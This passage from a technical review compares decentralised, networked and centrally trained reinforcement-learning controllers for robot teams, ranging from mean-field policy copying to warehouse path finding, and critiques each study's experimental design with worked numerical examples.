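The averaging lets a robot learn about rewards it never receives. Suppose robots 3, 7 and 8 stand in a line, and each can reach only the robots next to it. Robot 3 makes a delivery and raises one parameter of its critic from 0 to 0.9, while the other two still have 0. In each exchange, a robot gives each neighbour's value a weight of one third and its own value the remaining weight. After one exchange the three values are 0.6, 0.3 and 0, and after two they are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. With further exchanges all three approach 0.3, the average of the three corrections. The critics therefore come to estimate the team's average return, although the robots never send each other their rewards.

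Zhang, Yang and colleagues proved that the method converges if the critic is a linear function of fixed features. But the critic takes the team's full state **s** and every robot's action as input, so the number of possible inputs still grows exponentially with the number of robots.

### Populations that copy good policies

Benjamin and Abate avoid this growth by treating the other robots as a crowd. In a mean-field game, agents are interchangeable, so an agent's reward depends only on its own position, its own move and the share of the population at each location. A grid of 8 × 8 cells needs 64 such shares, whether the population is 50 or 5,000. The solution is an equilibrium, a policy that is each agent's best choice when all the others follow it. The theory is exact for an infinite crowd. For N agents, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so quadrupling the number of agents halves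 it.

In the version from 2023, each agent sees only its own cell. The agents learn during one continuous run, because nobody can keep putting a deployed fleet back at its starting positions. They repeat the following cycle 200 or 400 times:

1. **Estimate values.** Each agent follows its policy for 500 steps and stores what happened. It then goes through the stored steps 100 times in random order, and each time moves its estimate Q(s, a) a tenth of the way towards r + 0.9 Q(s′, a′).
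2. **Update the policy.** For each cell, the agent chooses the move probabilities u that maximise Σ_a u(a)Q(s, a) − ‖u − π(s)‖²/(2η). The second term penalises large changes from the old policy π.
3. **Score it.** The agent follows the new policy for 100 steps and adds up the discounted rewards to get a score σ.
4. **Broadcast.** It sends the policy and the score to every agent within range.
5. **Adopt.** It picks one policy from those it has received and its own, taking policy j with probability exp(σ_j/τ) / Σ_x exp(σ_x/τ).

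The temperature τ controls how strongly the scores affect an agent's choice of policy. If an agent chooses among three policies with scores of 2, 1 and 0, then at τ = 1 it picks them with probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. At τ = 0.1 it almost always picks the best, and at τ = 100 it picks nearly at random. Benjamin and Abate start with a very low temperature and multiply it by ten every ten cycles. By their formula, a run of 200 cycles starts at 10^−16 and reaches 1 only after about 150 cycles, so for most of the run an agent copies the highest-scoring policy it hears about.

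They compare this scheme with two others. Independent learners carry out the first two steps and keep their own policies. In the central version, one agent carries out those steps and all the others receive its policy.

Most of the experiments used 250 agents on an 8 × 8 grid. In the "cluster" task, agents earn more when more of the population is in their cell, and they must choose a meeting place themselves. In "target agreement", each corner has a target, and agents earn a reward only at a target, in proportion to the share of the population there. The broadcast radius ranged from 0.2 to 1.0 of the grid's diagonal, and the agents communicated once per cycle.

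In the cluster task, the independent learners hardly improved, while networked agents at every radius above 0.2 matched the central learner and sometimes did better. In target agreement, networked agents also earned much more reward than independent ones. Networking helped less consistently on a 16 × 16 grid, where the same population is a quarter as dense. Networked agents at all radii still did about as well as the central learner at clustering, but in target agreement only those with radii of 0.8 and 1.0 did better than independent agents.

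Benjamin and Abate also measured exploitability, which is how much one agent could gain by changing its policy while the others keep theirs. In tasks that reward gathering, this measure can be misleading, and the average return is a better guide. When everyone wanders at random, a single agent has no crowd to join and can gain little by changing, so even a population that has learned nothing has low exploitability.

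Two features of the set-up limit how far the results apply to robots. In the 2023 experiments the crowd affects rewards but not movement, so 250 agents can share 64 cells without blocking each other. Benjamin and Abate also chose settings near the low end of those they tried, with little experience per cycle, to show that communication helps when value estimates are poor. They found that its advantage over independent learning grew as the estimates got worse, so a fleet with plenty of data might gain less.

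### From an intermediate guarantee to a claim of superiority

In the 2023 paper, Benjamin and Abate prove upper limits on each group's expected distance from the equilibrium policy. The limit for networked learners is no lower than the central learner's and no higher than the independent learners'. The theory covers agents whose scores are arbitrary labels, unrelated to the quality of their policies. Copying helps even with arbitrary labels because it leaves fewer different policies in the population, which makes each agent's value estimates less biased.

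The size of the gap depends on the network's diameter d, the largest number of links between any two agents, and on the number C of communication rounds. For a fixed, connected network in which agents always copy the highest label, the difference from the central limit is on the order of

(1 − 1/d)^C if C < d, and 0 if C ≥ d.

With a diameter of 5, one round leaves 80% of the gap, three rounds leave about half, and five rounds close it.

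These are limits on the error, so they don't prove that the groups' actual results fall in the same order. They also apply to an algorithm that is too slow to use. When Benjamin and Abate removed the store of past steps to match the theoretical version more closely, none of the three groups had improved noticeably after 400 cycles. The store makes learning practical, but the guarantees don't hold when it is used.

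A year later, in *Networked Communication for Mean-Field Games with Function Approximation and Empirical Mean-Field Estimation*, Benjamin and Abate (2024) made the stronger claim that networked agents can learn faster than both independent and centrally trained ones. They replaced the tables of values with neural networks, which let them use 500 agents on grids of up to 100 × 100 cells. Agents now broadcast their neural networks' parameters. To keep learning stable, the training penalises moves that were unlikely under the previous policy.

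Some of the new tasks require agents to know how the agents are distributed over the grid. In one, a shark heads for the most crowded cell, and agents earn more by staying together but far from the shark. Each agent counts the others in the cells it can see, exchanges counts with its neighbours, and assumes that the uncounted agents are spread evenly over the remaining cells. If it has counted 300 of 500 agents in 40 of 100 cells, it estimates 3.3 agents in each of the other 60. With a single exchange of counts, the agents earned almost as much as agents that knew the true distribution, except that those with small radii did slightly worse in a task that required pushing an object to the edge of the grid.

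*Networked Communication for Decentralised Cooperative Agents in Mean-Field Control* extends the method to teams that maximise their average reward. Agents estimate that average by passing on their rewards, each labelled with the identity of the agent that earned it to avoid double counting. They learn from the team's average but score their policies by their own returns. This partly solves the credit assignment problem, because a policy of idling while others succeed gets a low score and is unlikely to spread.

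The comparisons with the central learner across the three papers came out as follows.

| Year | Task | Return of networked agents compared with the central learner |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Cluster, 8 × 8 grid | Similar or at times higher, except at radius 0.2 |
| 2023 | Cluster, 16 × 16 grid | Similar |
| 2024 | Cluster, target agreement and spreading out, 100 × 100 grid | Higher |
| 2024 | Target agreement, 50 × 50 grid | Higher |
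| 2024 | Cluster, 50 × 50 grid | Higher at almost all radii |
| 2024 | Pushing an object, 10 × 10 grid | Higher, except at the smallest radius |
| 2024 | Evading a shark, 10 × 10 grid | Similar |
| 2025 | Cluster and target agreement | Lower at radii 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 |
| 2025 | Spreading out, covering targets, finding quiet places near a target, forming a ring | Higher at all radii |

Networked agents also earned more than independent ones in every task from 2024 and 2025.

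### A central learner that doesn't choose

The central learner in these comparisons is unusually weak, because it is one arbitrary agent whose new policy is sent to all the others, good or bad. The networked agents produce hundreds of new policies, test them all, and favour the ones that score well.

Suppose, for example, that the quality of each new policy is a random draw from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. On average, an arbitrary agent's policy is worth 0 and the best of ten is worth 1.54. If the scores contain random errors as large as the real differences between policies, the highest-scoring of the ten is still worth 1.09.

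Agents in the experiments often choose among many more than ten policies. On the 100 × 100 grid, a radius of 0.2 is about 28 cells, which covers about a quarter of the floor. With 500 agents spread evenly, one in the middle hears from about 120 others, and the best of 120 draws scores about 2.6. A centre that collected all 500 scores and sent out the best policy would get 3.04. In this calculation, the selecting centre does better than the networked agents, and the arbitrary centre does far worse than both.

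The theorem behind the claim makes the same comparison. Benjamin and Abate prove that if the scores rank the policies correctly and all networked agents end up with the same policy, that policy is better on average than one picked at random. If agents always copy the highest score and exchange policies for enough rounds, they all end up with the best policy in the population. A centre that selected by score would send out the same policy, so the theorem shows a benefit of selection that a centre could also have.

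A 2023 experiment by Benjamin and Abate supports this reading. They fixed the temperature at 100 for an entire run. Since rewards were at most 1 and the discount factor was 0.9, no score could exceed 10, and the best policy was at most 11% more likely to be copied than the worst. Agents still exchanged policies but hardly favoured the better ones. In target agreement, they no longer did better than independent learners. In the cluster task, they still earned higher returns than independent learners at several radii, though by a smaller margin, and fell behind the central learner.

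The central learner also wastes most of the available experience. In each cycle of the 2023 experiments, 250 agents take 500 steps each to estimate values, 125,000 in total, but the central learner uses only one agent's 500. If the agents' errors were independent, pooling all the data would make the errors about 16 times smaller. The real gain would be less, because all the agents experience the same crowd. In the later papers, the central version receives the true distribution of the population, which the networked agents have to estimate, but it still learns from one agent's experience.

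A selecting centre wouldn't necessarily need more communication than the peer-to-peer scheme. Each robot could update its own policy and report only its score, and the centre could then fetch the best policy and broadcast it. With 500 robots, each cycle would require sending 500 numbers and transmitting a network twice. In the peer-to-peer scheme, all 500 robots transmit their whole network every round. The advantage of the peer-to-peer scheme is that no radio has to reach the entire fleet.

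The results from 2025 give some idea of how a selecting centre would perform, because at a radius of 1.0 every agent hears every other. Larger radii did better in the two tasks that reward gathering, so something close to central selection worked best there. In the four tasks that reward spreading out, smaller radii generally did better. *Networked Communication for Decentralised Cooperative Agents in Mean-Field Control* attributes this to diversity, since short-range communication lets different groups keep different policies, which helps them cover different places. In these tasks, local copying had an advantage over giving everyone the best policy. But the central version in the experiment had to give all 500 agents the same policy, and a centre could instead hand out several, for example by sending one group of robots to each target.

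### Failed updates and new arrivals

Benjamin and Abate also tested learning under two kinds of disruption. In the first, every learner had a 50% chance of failing to update its policy in each cycle. When the central learner fails, no agent improves, so a run of 200 cycles has only about 100 updates. But an agent with ten neighbours goes without a new policy only if it and all ten neighbours fail, which happens about once in 2,048 cycles.

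In the cluster task, the networked agents clearly did better than both other groups, and the independent learners made almost no progress. In the target agreement task, the networked agents did better than the independent ones at every radius and for long periods learned much faster than the central version.

This is good evidence that many learners protect a team against failed updates. It is weaker evidence against centralisation, because a centre could also run several learners and send out a policy from one that succeeded. Every agent kept moving and every radio kept working throughout the test, so it doesn't cover a robot that breaks down in a corridor or a message that never arrives.

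In the second test, 50 agents began learning, and 200 more joined partway through. Newcomers with radios could copy a policy from the original group almost at once, while independent newcomers had to start from nothing. In the target agreement task, the arrivals set the independent learners back considerably. The central version took a long time to recover, while networked agents with a radius of 1.0 showed no disturbance. In the cluster task, the independent learners' return rose when the newcomers arrived, but only because there were more agents to encounter.

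The central version's slow recovery is surprising, since newcomers receive its policy in the next cycle. The slow recovery may be another effect of relying on one agent's updates, which vary in quality. A centre that selected among updates might recover as quickly as the agents with the largest radius.

When robots copy policies by score, every robot in range would copy the policy of a faulty robot that reported a very high score, and at low temperatures the copies would replace better policies almost immediately. Benjamin and Abate acknowledge that faulty or hostile agents could spread bad policies this way, and leave the problem to later work.

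### Sharing data with two neighbours

Malucelli, Domini and colleagues (2025) at the University of Bologna used a stronger central learner in *Neighbor-Based Decentralized Training Strategies for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They trained teams of four agents to collect items scattered over a plane. Each agent saw its three nearest teammates and the three nearest items, and remembered the previous three steps. It earned 100 points whenever any agent collected an item it could see, with smaller rewards for approaching items and keeping apart, and smaller penalties for colliding and taking time. The central learner trained on data from all the agents and gave each a policy to run on its own observations.

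The researchers compared this with fully independent learning and three ways of learning from the two nearest neighbours. In experience sharing, an agent copies a sample of its neighbours' recorded steps into its store and learns from them as if they were its own. In neighbour averaging, it mixes their network parameters into its own. In neighbour consensus, it replaces its network with that of the neighbour whose recent reward is highest.

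The central learner improved faster than the independent learners and finished the task in fewer steps. Experience sharing and averaging did about as well as the central learner, and made learning more stable than for the independent learners. Consensus did no better than the independent learners.

Consensus failed even though, of the three methods, it is the most similar to the copying that worked so well for Benjamin and Abate. Malucelli and colleagues suggest that their rule may be too simple, but its definition points to a more specific problem. Each agent chooses the best of its neighbours, excluding itself, so an agent with a recent reward of 2,000 would discard its network for one from a neighbour with 1,500. Each agent also has far fewer networks to choose from, and in the earlier calculation the best of two draws was worth only 0.56.

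Malucelli and colleagues then tested zero-shot scaling by running the trained policies, without retraining, on teams of 8, 16 and 32 agents. Policies from the central learner, averaging and experience sharing still worked well. Those from independent learners and consensus took longer and gave less consistent results. The test shows that local policies can work in teams eight times as large, whether or not a central learner produced them, but not that 32 agents could learn together from scratch.

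Every method needed only modest communication, under 25 megabytes for up to ten neighbours. Experience sharing needed the least, because a few recorded steps take up less memory than a neural network. It is therefore better suited to robots with slow radios than the other successful method.

The study is small, and its description contains some errors. The printed formula for averaging adds the neighbours' average parameters to an agent's own without reducing the agent's own share, so the parameters would grow with every exchange. The researchers report 42 training runs, although six methods with ten random seeds each would make 60. The sixth method, MAPPO, trains local policies using a central value network, and it did worse than all the others. But training lasted only 50 episodes of at most 300 steps, which is very little for a method that discards its data after each update, so MAPPO's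 poor result is weak evidence against central training.

Even so, the comparison is fairer than Benjamin and Abate's in one important respect, because the central learner could use every agent's data. Learners that communicated with their peers performed as well as it did, but no better.

### Learned rewards without communication

*On the Fundamental Limitations of Decentralized Learnable Reward Shaping* (Akella, 2025) reports a much larger advantage for central training. Reward shaping rewards a learner for progress towards its goal, not only for reaching it. In Akella's method, each agent learns its own extra reward from local observations, adds it to the reward it already receives, and trains its policy on the total. If this worked, robots might coordinate without a central learner or exchanging messages.

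In Akella's simulation, three agents had to cover three landmarks without colliding. Akella trained each team for 5,000 episodes of 25 steps, with three random seeds. MAPPO, which uses central training, finished with an average reward of 1.92, compared with −24.20 for the agents with learned rewards and −23.19 for Independent PPO, in which each agent learned separately without learned rewards. The learned rewards made no significant difference. Akella concludes that central training is necessary for tasks that require close coordination.

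The results are too odd to support such a general conclusion. MAPPO's agents earned by far the highest reward but covered an average of only 0.27 of the three landmarks, compared with 0.89 for the agents with learned rewards and 0.96 for the independent learners. None of the teams had really learned the task. Akella explains MAPPO's result as a better strategy, in which agents position themselves to keep the total distance to the landmarks small. That is possible if they hover just outside the distance that counts as covering a landmark. But the basic reward only penalises distance and collisions, so a positive total has to come from the added bonuses for covering or approaching landmarks.

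Other details add to the doubt. In at least one run, MAPPO started with a return of about 19, far above its final average. According to the text, the learned rewards improved coverage by 7.5% over independent learning, but the reported figures show a reduction of that size.

Like the Bologna study, the experiment shows that agents learning alone can fall well behind centrally trained ones, even in a team of three. It doesn't test learners that communicate with peers, because the agents exchanged no data, values or policies.

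## Simulations comparing controllers for small teams

Other simulations compare robots that choose their own moves with a central controller that commands the whole team. Most involve three to twelve robots. The two sides often differ in what they observe or how they learn, as well as in who decides, so many results have more than one possible explanation.

### Quadcopters that gather at one point

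Mahran, Gamal and colleagues (2026), in *Network Distributed Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Consensus Control of Quadcopters*, trained three simulated quadcopters (small four-rotor aircraft) to settle on a meeting point and gather there. On each quadcopter, a neural network called the planner moves an imaginary point across a plane, and a flight controller makes the aircraft follow that point. Each planner receives its own velocity and the relative positions and velocities of its two neighbours. Its reward rises as it gets closer to them. Once the average distance among the three falls below 0.2 metres, it also earns a reward for keeping still.

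The central controller is one network that receives every robot's velocity and the relative position of every pair, and sets every robot's acceleration. It learns from the robots' average reward. The central controller and the local planners both trained on three robots. In ten test runs, the local planners took an average of 3.7 seconds to reach agreement, and the central controller took 3.6. The local planners finished closer together, with an error of 1 millimetre compared with 7 for the central controller.

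In a team of three, however, a robot's two neighbours are the rest of the team, so the planners had essentially the same information as the central controller. The experiment shows that three separate policies can match a joint one when every robot sees everything, but it does not show how they compare when robots see less.

Mahran and colleagues then reused the three policies in larger teams without retraining. Each robot was still linked to two others, and the test used only the imaginary points, not the aircraft.

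| Robots | Minutes to settle | Final error in metres |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.001 |
| 20 | 0.94 | 0.012 |
| 50 | 4.23 | 0.053 |
| 100 | 12.52 | 0.160 |
| 250 | 32.17 | 0.644 |

They attribute the slowdown to the time that information takes to spread. If every robot has two links, a connected team forms a ring, and in a ring of 250 the farthest robots influence each other only through 124 others. A controller with all the positions could compute their average and send every robot straight there. If the robots started within the 6-metre square used for training, this would take a few seconds at the accelerations the study allows. The local policy still works with 250 robots, but a simple central rule could be hundreds of times faster.

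Mahran and colleagues did not train a central controller on more than three robots. They argue that its input would become too large, at 10,100 numbers for 100 robots. But the input grows this fast only because it lists every pair of robots separately, and the positions and velocities of 100 robots come to 400 numbers.

The final error may also arise because the reward depends only on neighbours. For example, the 250 points could end up along a line, with their positions rising and falling smoothly around the ring. With an error of 0.64 metres, the team would then stretch over 1.8 metres, but neighbours would be at most 2.3 centimetres apart. By the study's formula, every planner would earn at least 98% of the maximum reward for closeness, as well as the reward for keeping still, so it would have little reason to correct the remaining error.

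### Learned messages for avoiding collisions

The robots in Koirala and Campbell (2026), *Learning Communication-Conditioned Generative Policies for Decentralized Multi-Agent Collision Avoidance*, must cross a shared floor to separate goals without touching. Each robot observes the distance and direction of its goal, its own size and preferred speed, and the relative position and velocity of the nearest robot. It learns by imitating an older learned policy that receives the state of every robot. All the training recordings show four robots.

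At each step, a robot's network turns its observation into a message, which is a list of numbers with no fixed meaning. The receiving robot scores each incoming message and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. For example, scores of 2, 0 and 0 give weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. The robot combines the messages using these weights and feeds the result into its policy, together with its own observation. The policy then produces a short sequence of moves, but the robot carries out only the first before repeating the process. During training, another network with access to global coordinates helps shape the messages, so this is centralised training with decentralised execution.

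Koirala and Campbell measured the share of robots that reached their goals without a collision.

| Policy | 4 robots | 8 robots |
|---|---|---|
| Expert that receives every robot's state | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Full method with learned messages | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Simpler imitation with messages | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Simpler imitation without messages | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| One central network imitating the expert | 0.63 | No result |

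The full method comes close to the expert, even in teams twice as large as the one it trained on. In teams of eight, though, 8% of robots fail to arrive safely, compared with 2% under the expert. Messages clearly help, but the full method's results exaggerate their value. Its success rate with four robots drops to 0.31 without messages, while the simpler policy reaches 0.62 without them.

The central network's poor result is weak evidence against central control. The network received all four robots' observations, but each was relative to that robot's own position and heading, and Koirala and Campbell point out that the network had no common map on which to place the robots. The expert did much better with complete information in a more usable form, but it isn't strictly a central controller, since it chooses each robot's move from that robot's point of view.

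The local policies also depend on a lot of communication. Every robot combines messages from all the others, so in a team of eight each receives seven messages per step. A team that shares this much information is close to the limiting case in which, as Amato notes, a decentralised team can do everything a central controller can.

### Three arms lifting one disk

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multiagent Reinforcement Learning with Collective Influence Estimation*, simulated three robot arms holding a disk by a ring-shaped handle. The arms must lift the disk from 0.90 to 1.36 metres while keeping it level. An attempt ends early if the disk tilts by more than 45 degrees or if a gripper's distance to the centre changes too much from its original value. All the arms earn the same reward, which rises with the disk's height and falls with its tilt.

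The central controller receives six joint angles from each arm and the disk's height and tilt, 20 numbers in all, and sets the speeds of nine joints. Luo and colleagues compared it with two kinds of independent learner. In the plain version, each arm observes its own joints and the disk, controls three joints, and exchanges no data with the others during training or afterwards. The second version gives each arm an extra network that outputs two numbers, which are meant to represent the other arms' combined influence on the disk. Predicting the other arms' joint movements separately would take six numbers with three arms, and three more for each additional arm.

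Each method had ten training runs of 40,000 attempts. The central controller learned the task in all ten. The arms with influence estimates learned it in nine, but more slowly, and in the tenth run they lifted the disk only to about 1.3 metres. The plain independent learners did much worse and had not converged properly by the end of training.

The two better methods had ten and nine successes, a difference too small to show that either is better. The study is therefore a rare case in which robots that learn separately, without exchanging messages, do about as well as a central controller on a task that demands close coordination.

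But it's unclear why the estimates help. The extra network's only inputs are the disk's height and tilt, which the arm's policy receives anyway, so it adds no information about the other arms. Luo and colleagues also train it to raise the arm's own predicted return, without comparing its output with what the other arms did. Any benefit must come from a change in how the arm learns. For example, the extra network may lead each arm to act as if its teammates will cooperate. Testing a plain learner with the same total number of parameters would show whether network size matters.

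When Luo and colleagues trained the policies further with errors in the disk measurements, the separate learners earned higher returns than the central controller. But they continued only one policy of each kind, so the difference may be chance, and they also lowered the target height to 1.25 metres. They tested no team larger than three. For ten arms, a central network of the same design would need 62 inputs and 30 outputs, which is small by current standards.

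### Following targets and watching places

In *Submodular Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Effective Online Distributed Task Allocation*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) simulated robots that follow moving targets in a square 100 metres on each side. The robots move at constant speed and choose among 12 steering actions. They can sense targets within 10 metres and communicate with teammates within 25 metres. For each target, only the nearest robot scores, from 1 at zero distance down to 0 at 10 metres.

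The policies learn through centralised training, in which each robot receives a difference reward, equal to the team's score minus the score the team would have had without that robot. Suppose two robots are 4 and 5 metres from the only target and score 0.6 and 0.5. Removing the nearer robot would lower the team's score by 0.1, but removing the farther one would not change it, so the farther robot receives no reward for following a target that its teammate already covers better.

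The central controller is a greedy algorithm, which needs no training. It goes through the robots one at a time and gives each the move that adds most to the team's score, given the moves already assigned. One version uses information about all the targets, and the other uses information only about those within the robots' sensing range. Both versions plan only one step ahead, so a better central planner might well outperform them.

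With 12 robots and 12 targets, the best local policies matched or beat the greedy algorithm with global sensing. Liu and colleagues then took policies trained on at most 12 robots and tested them in teams of up to 48, with equal numbers of robots and targets. They enlarged the map and the sensing range together to keep the difficulty roughly constant. In these tests, the local policies scored only 50–65% as high as the greedy algorithm with local sensing.

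Liu and colleagues say that the advantage of central coordination grows with the number of robots and targets. That is plausible, because the greedy algorithm can stop distant robots from converging on the same target. But the local policies were also tested outside their training conditions, which isn't a problem for the greedy algorithm because it doesn't learn. Training a local policy on 48 robots would show how much of the gap comes from deciding locally.

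In a second task, up to five robots had to cover the most valuable cells of a 30 × 30 grid. With a fixed team, the local policy came close to the central greedy algorithm on one of three kinds of map and did worse on the other two. When robots joined and left during the run, the central algorithm, which had all the information but planned only one step ahead, became less reliable. Another greedy method with weaker coordination overtook it on two of the three kinds of map.

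*Fully Decentralized and Safety-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Control on Networks* (Rogalski and Welikala, 2026) reports a case in which independent learners beat a learned central policy. Four agents move between 50, 100 or 200 connected places, some of which need regular visits. Uncertainty about each of those places rises by 1 per step while no agent is there and falls by 1 per step while one is. Each independent learner keeps its own map of what it last saw and shares nothing. In the central version, the agents share a map and networks.

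The independent learners' average total uncertainty was 1,736, which is 26% below the central policy's 2,357. But they left some places unvisited for much longer, with an average longest gap of 1,177 steps, compared with 322 for the central policy. An algorithm with complete information did better than both on each measure, with an average total uncertainty of 1,128 and an average longest gap of 277 steps.

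A hand-written rule accounts for much of the independent learners' success. It removes any move to a place whose predicted uncertainty is less than 90% of the highest. Without this rule, their average uncertainty was 3,006, the same as for agents that moved at random. The central policy also had only one random seed, compared with three for the others. The reported gaps of over 1,000 steps are inconsistent with test runs of 500 steps. The result is weak evidence that separate learning is better, even for a task as loosely connected as this one.

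### One network for eight arms

A factory cell with several arms is a hard test of central control, because any arm may do any task and the arms can collide. In *RoboBallet*, Lai, Go and colleagues (2025) trained one network to direct up to eight arms, each with seven joints, to reach 40 positions among 30 obstacles. Every tenth of a second, the network sets the speed of every joint, 56 in all with eight arms. Its output also determines which arm does which task, and in what order.

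The network represents the cell as a graph in which every arm, task and obstacle is a node, and links carry information such as the nodes' relative positions. The same small set of learned functions processes every link of a given type, so what the network learns about one arm avoiding another applies to every pair of arms. The number of parameters stays the same as the cell grows. This weight sharing happens inside a central controller, so it isn't an advantage only of decentralised teams.

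Lai and colleagues trained the network in simulation on random layouts. Training took a similar number of steps for four arms as for eight, although each step took 80 milliseconds instead of 52. Once trained, the network takes about 0.3 milliseconds per decision on a graphics processor, or 30 on a single core of an ordinary processor, both well within the 100 milliseconds available.

Going from four arms to eight also reduced the average completion time for sets of 20 tasks from about 7.5 seconds to 4.5. Lai and colleagues call this a reduction of 60%, but it is 40%. That is close to what one would expect, because with four arms each does five tasks, and with eight the busiest do three.

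In a simpler test, Lai and colleagues assigned five tasks to each of four arms and searched every possible order, using a standard method to plan the movements between tasks. RoboBallet's times were competitive with those from this much slower search. The study didn't test a decentralised rival, so it can't show that local decisions would do worse, but it does show that the number of joint actions doesn't prevent central control of eight arms. The tasks only involve reaching a position, and cooperative handling of objects is left to later work.

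### Central networks for larger teams

Researchers have also reduced the computation that central networks need for large teams. Many earlier designs used attention, in which the network compares every agent with every other, so ten agents require 100 comparisons and a thousand require a million. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective State-Space Models* (2024) describes a replacement whose computation grows in proportion to the number of agents. The replacement performed as well as the Multi-Agent Transformer on standard tests.

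Mahjoub, Abramowitz and colleagues (2025), in *Sable*, use a related method called retention. The network goes through the agents' observations in sequence and adds each one to a running summary of fixed size, instead of comparing every pair. The summary also carries information from earlier steps. They tested Sable in six simulated environments, some with very many agents. According to *Oryx* (2025), which adapts the design to learn from recorded data, Sable's computation during use grows linearly with the number of agents and doesn't increase as a run gets longer. The research company InstaDeep (2025) reports stable performance for Oryx with 50 agents.

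These networks weaken the argument that central learning must fail with more than a few robots, but a central learner still has to collect every observation in time.

Older research relied heavily on battles in the video game StarCraft and mainly compared ways of training units that chose their own actions. In results collected in *MARLlib* (2022), Independent PPO and the centrally trained MAPPO both scored about 20.2 on one map, but on another Independent PPO scored 10.4 and MAPPO scored 16.9.

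### How tightly the robots' actions must fit together

The disk task shows why the members of some teams are hard to train separately. Suppose the arms grip the disk 30 centimetres from its centre, and the reward is the height in metres minus the tilt in radians. If one arm rises by 5 centimetres while the others stay still, the centre rises by 1.7 centimetres, the disk tilts by 6.3 degrees, and the reward falls by 0.09. If all three arms rise by 5 centimetres together, the disk stays level, and the reward is 0.13 higher than if the first arm had stayed still.

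The moving-target problem is severe for an arm that learns alone, because all three arms choose their movements at the same time. A central controller can try the three movements together.

Poor coordination does less harm in target tracking, because approaching a target that a teammate already covers may add nothing to the score but never lowers it. Collision avoidance falls in between, because only robots that are about to meet have to agree, and they can do so with a message.

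The tasks also differ in whether the reward splits into local parts. The quadcopters' team reward is a sum of terms that each depend on one robot and its two neighbours. In target tracking, the training program can work out a robot's contribution, called its difference reward, by recomputing the score without that robot. Liu and colleagues trained the same graph networks with difference rewards and with one shared score, and only the networks with difference rewards learned the task properly. The disk's reward is harder to divide, because taking away one arm would leave the other two with a different balancing problem.

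These two properties explain much of the pattern but not all of it. The quadcopters' reward splits neatly, and their actions never conflict because the reward has no penalty for collisions. But the local policies still became very slow in large teams, because finding a common meeting point requires information from everyone. The earlier result that influence fades exponentially with distance limits how much distant robots affect one robot's discounted return. A team can still need information from those distant robots to finish its task. None of these studies varied the coupling between robots while keeping the task and learning method the same, so the explanation is only a reasonable interpretation of a few different experiments.

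Central controllers can also take advantage of loose coupling, so it doesn't automatically favour decentralised control. RoboBallet's computation grows with the square of the number of arms when every arm is linked to every other. But two arms that can't reach the same space can't collide or compete for a task, so the network needs no link between them. Lai and colleagues point out that if a factory adds arms by extending the cell, and the unnecessary links are left out, the computation grows only in proportion to the number of arms.

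## Routing thousands of robots through shared space

Warehouse fleets can have thousands of robots, far more than the three to twelve in most of the comparisons above, so a limit on central control would matter most there. Researchers study routing in these fleets through a simplified problem called multi-agent path finding. The floor is a grid of free and blocked cells. Each robot has a starting cell and a goal, and at every time step it moves to one of the four neighbouring cells or waits. Two robots may not occupy the same cell, and two neighbours may not swap places. In the one-shot form of the problem, the task ends when every robot stands on its goal. In the lifelong form, a robot that arrives gets a new goal immediately, and researchers usually measure throughput, the number of goals the fleet reaches per time step.

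Most pairs of robots on a large floor never meet, but a jam can spread from one aisle to the next. A robot that sees only nearby cells can't plan a route around a jam outside its view.

### Why the first central planners stalled

A central controller can route a fleet by searching over joint plans. Conflict-based search, a standard method, first gives every robot its own shortest path, ignoring the others, then looks for a collision. If robots 3 and 7 would both enter the same cell at step 12, the planner makes two copies of the plan. It bars robot 3 from that cell at step 12 in one copy and robot 7 in the other, and finds the barred robot a new path. It always continues with the copy whose paths have the shortest total length, and stops when that copy has no collisions, so no collision-free plan has a shorter total. But each collision can double the number of copies, so 20 collisions can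 produce 2^20, or about a million.

Sartoretti, Kerr and colleagues used this difficulty to argue for decentralised policies in *PRIMAL* (2018). They wrote that most leading planners were central and "scale poorly past a few hundred agents". They added that real robots drift from their plans, and that a planner taking seconds or minutes can't keep correcting them.

In PRIMAL, each robot sees a block of 10 × 10 cells, including nearby robots and their goals, and knows the direction and distance of its own goal. All robots run copies of one network. The network learned by reinforcement in about half of the training episodes and by imitating a central planner, ODrM\*, in the rest. Without the imitation, it learned far more slowly and ended up with a much worse policy. So although the robots decided locally, training them well depended on a central planner.

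The results depended heavily on the number of obstacles. On an empty grid of 160 × 160 cells, PRIMAL almost always brought up to 1,024 robots to their goals, whereas the central planners became very slow with more than about 100. In a medium-sized world with few obstacles, it still succeeded more than 60% of the time with 512 robots, while every other method did poorly. In a small, cluttered world, it struggled with more than 8 robots, but ODrM\* coped with up to 64. PRIMAL's paths were sometimes more than twice as long as those of the other planners, partly because its robots had to follow stricter movement rules.

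The central planners in this test all searched for the best plan, or for one guaranteed to be within a set margin of the best. A warehouse needs neither guarantee, and central planners that give up both have since directed 10,000 simulated robots. The limit of a few hundred robots therefore applies to a type of search, not to central control in general.

### Settling for a good plan

Rolling-horizon planners reduce the search by resolving only the collisions expected in the next few steps. The robots carry out part of the plan, and the planner then replans from their new positions. This approach can still fail when robots are densely packed. Choe (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding with Shared Spatial Fields*, tested a rolling-horizon planner with 600 robots on a 64 × 64 grid and allowed it ten seconds per planning call. Nearly every call ran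 out of time, and the fleet reached only 0.9 goals per step, compared with 7.8 for a much simpler method, priority inheritance with backtracking (PIBT).

PIBT plans one step at a time, using priorities to decide which robots give way. Suppose robot 3 has the highest priority and wants the cell where robot 7 stands. Robot 7 inherits that priority for the step and must find another cell, which may require robot 8 to move. If robot 8 has nowhere to go, robot 7 tries its next-best cell. If robot 7 has no cell left to try, robot 3 must choose another. A robot's priority rises while it is travelling and drops when it reaches its goal, so different robots have the highest priority over time.

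Whether PIBT is decentralised is debatable. *Learning-guided Prioritized Planning for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Warehouse Automation* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) calls it decentralised because each choice depends on robots in adjacent cells. In simulations, however, one program runs the rule for the whole fleet. Physical robots could run it by passing radio messages along the chain of robots, but in a dense crowd the chain may be long, and every message would have to arrive before any robot moved.

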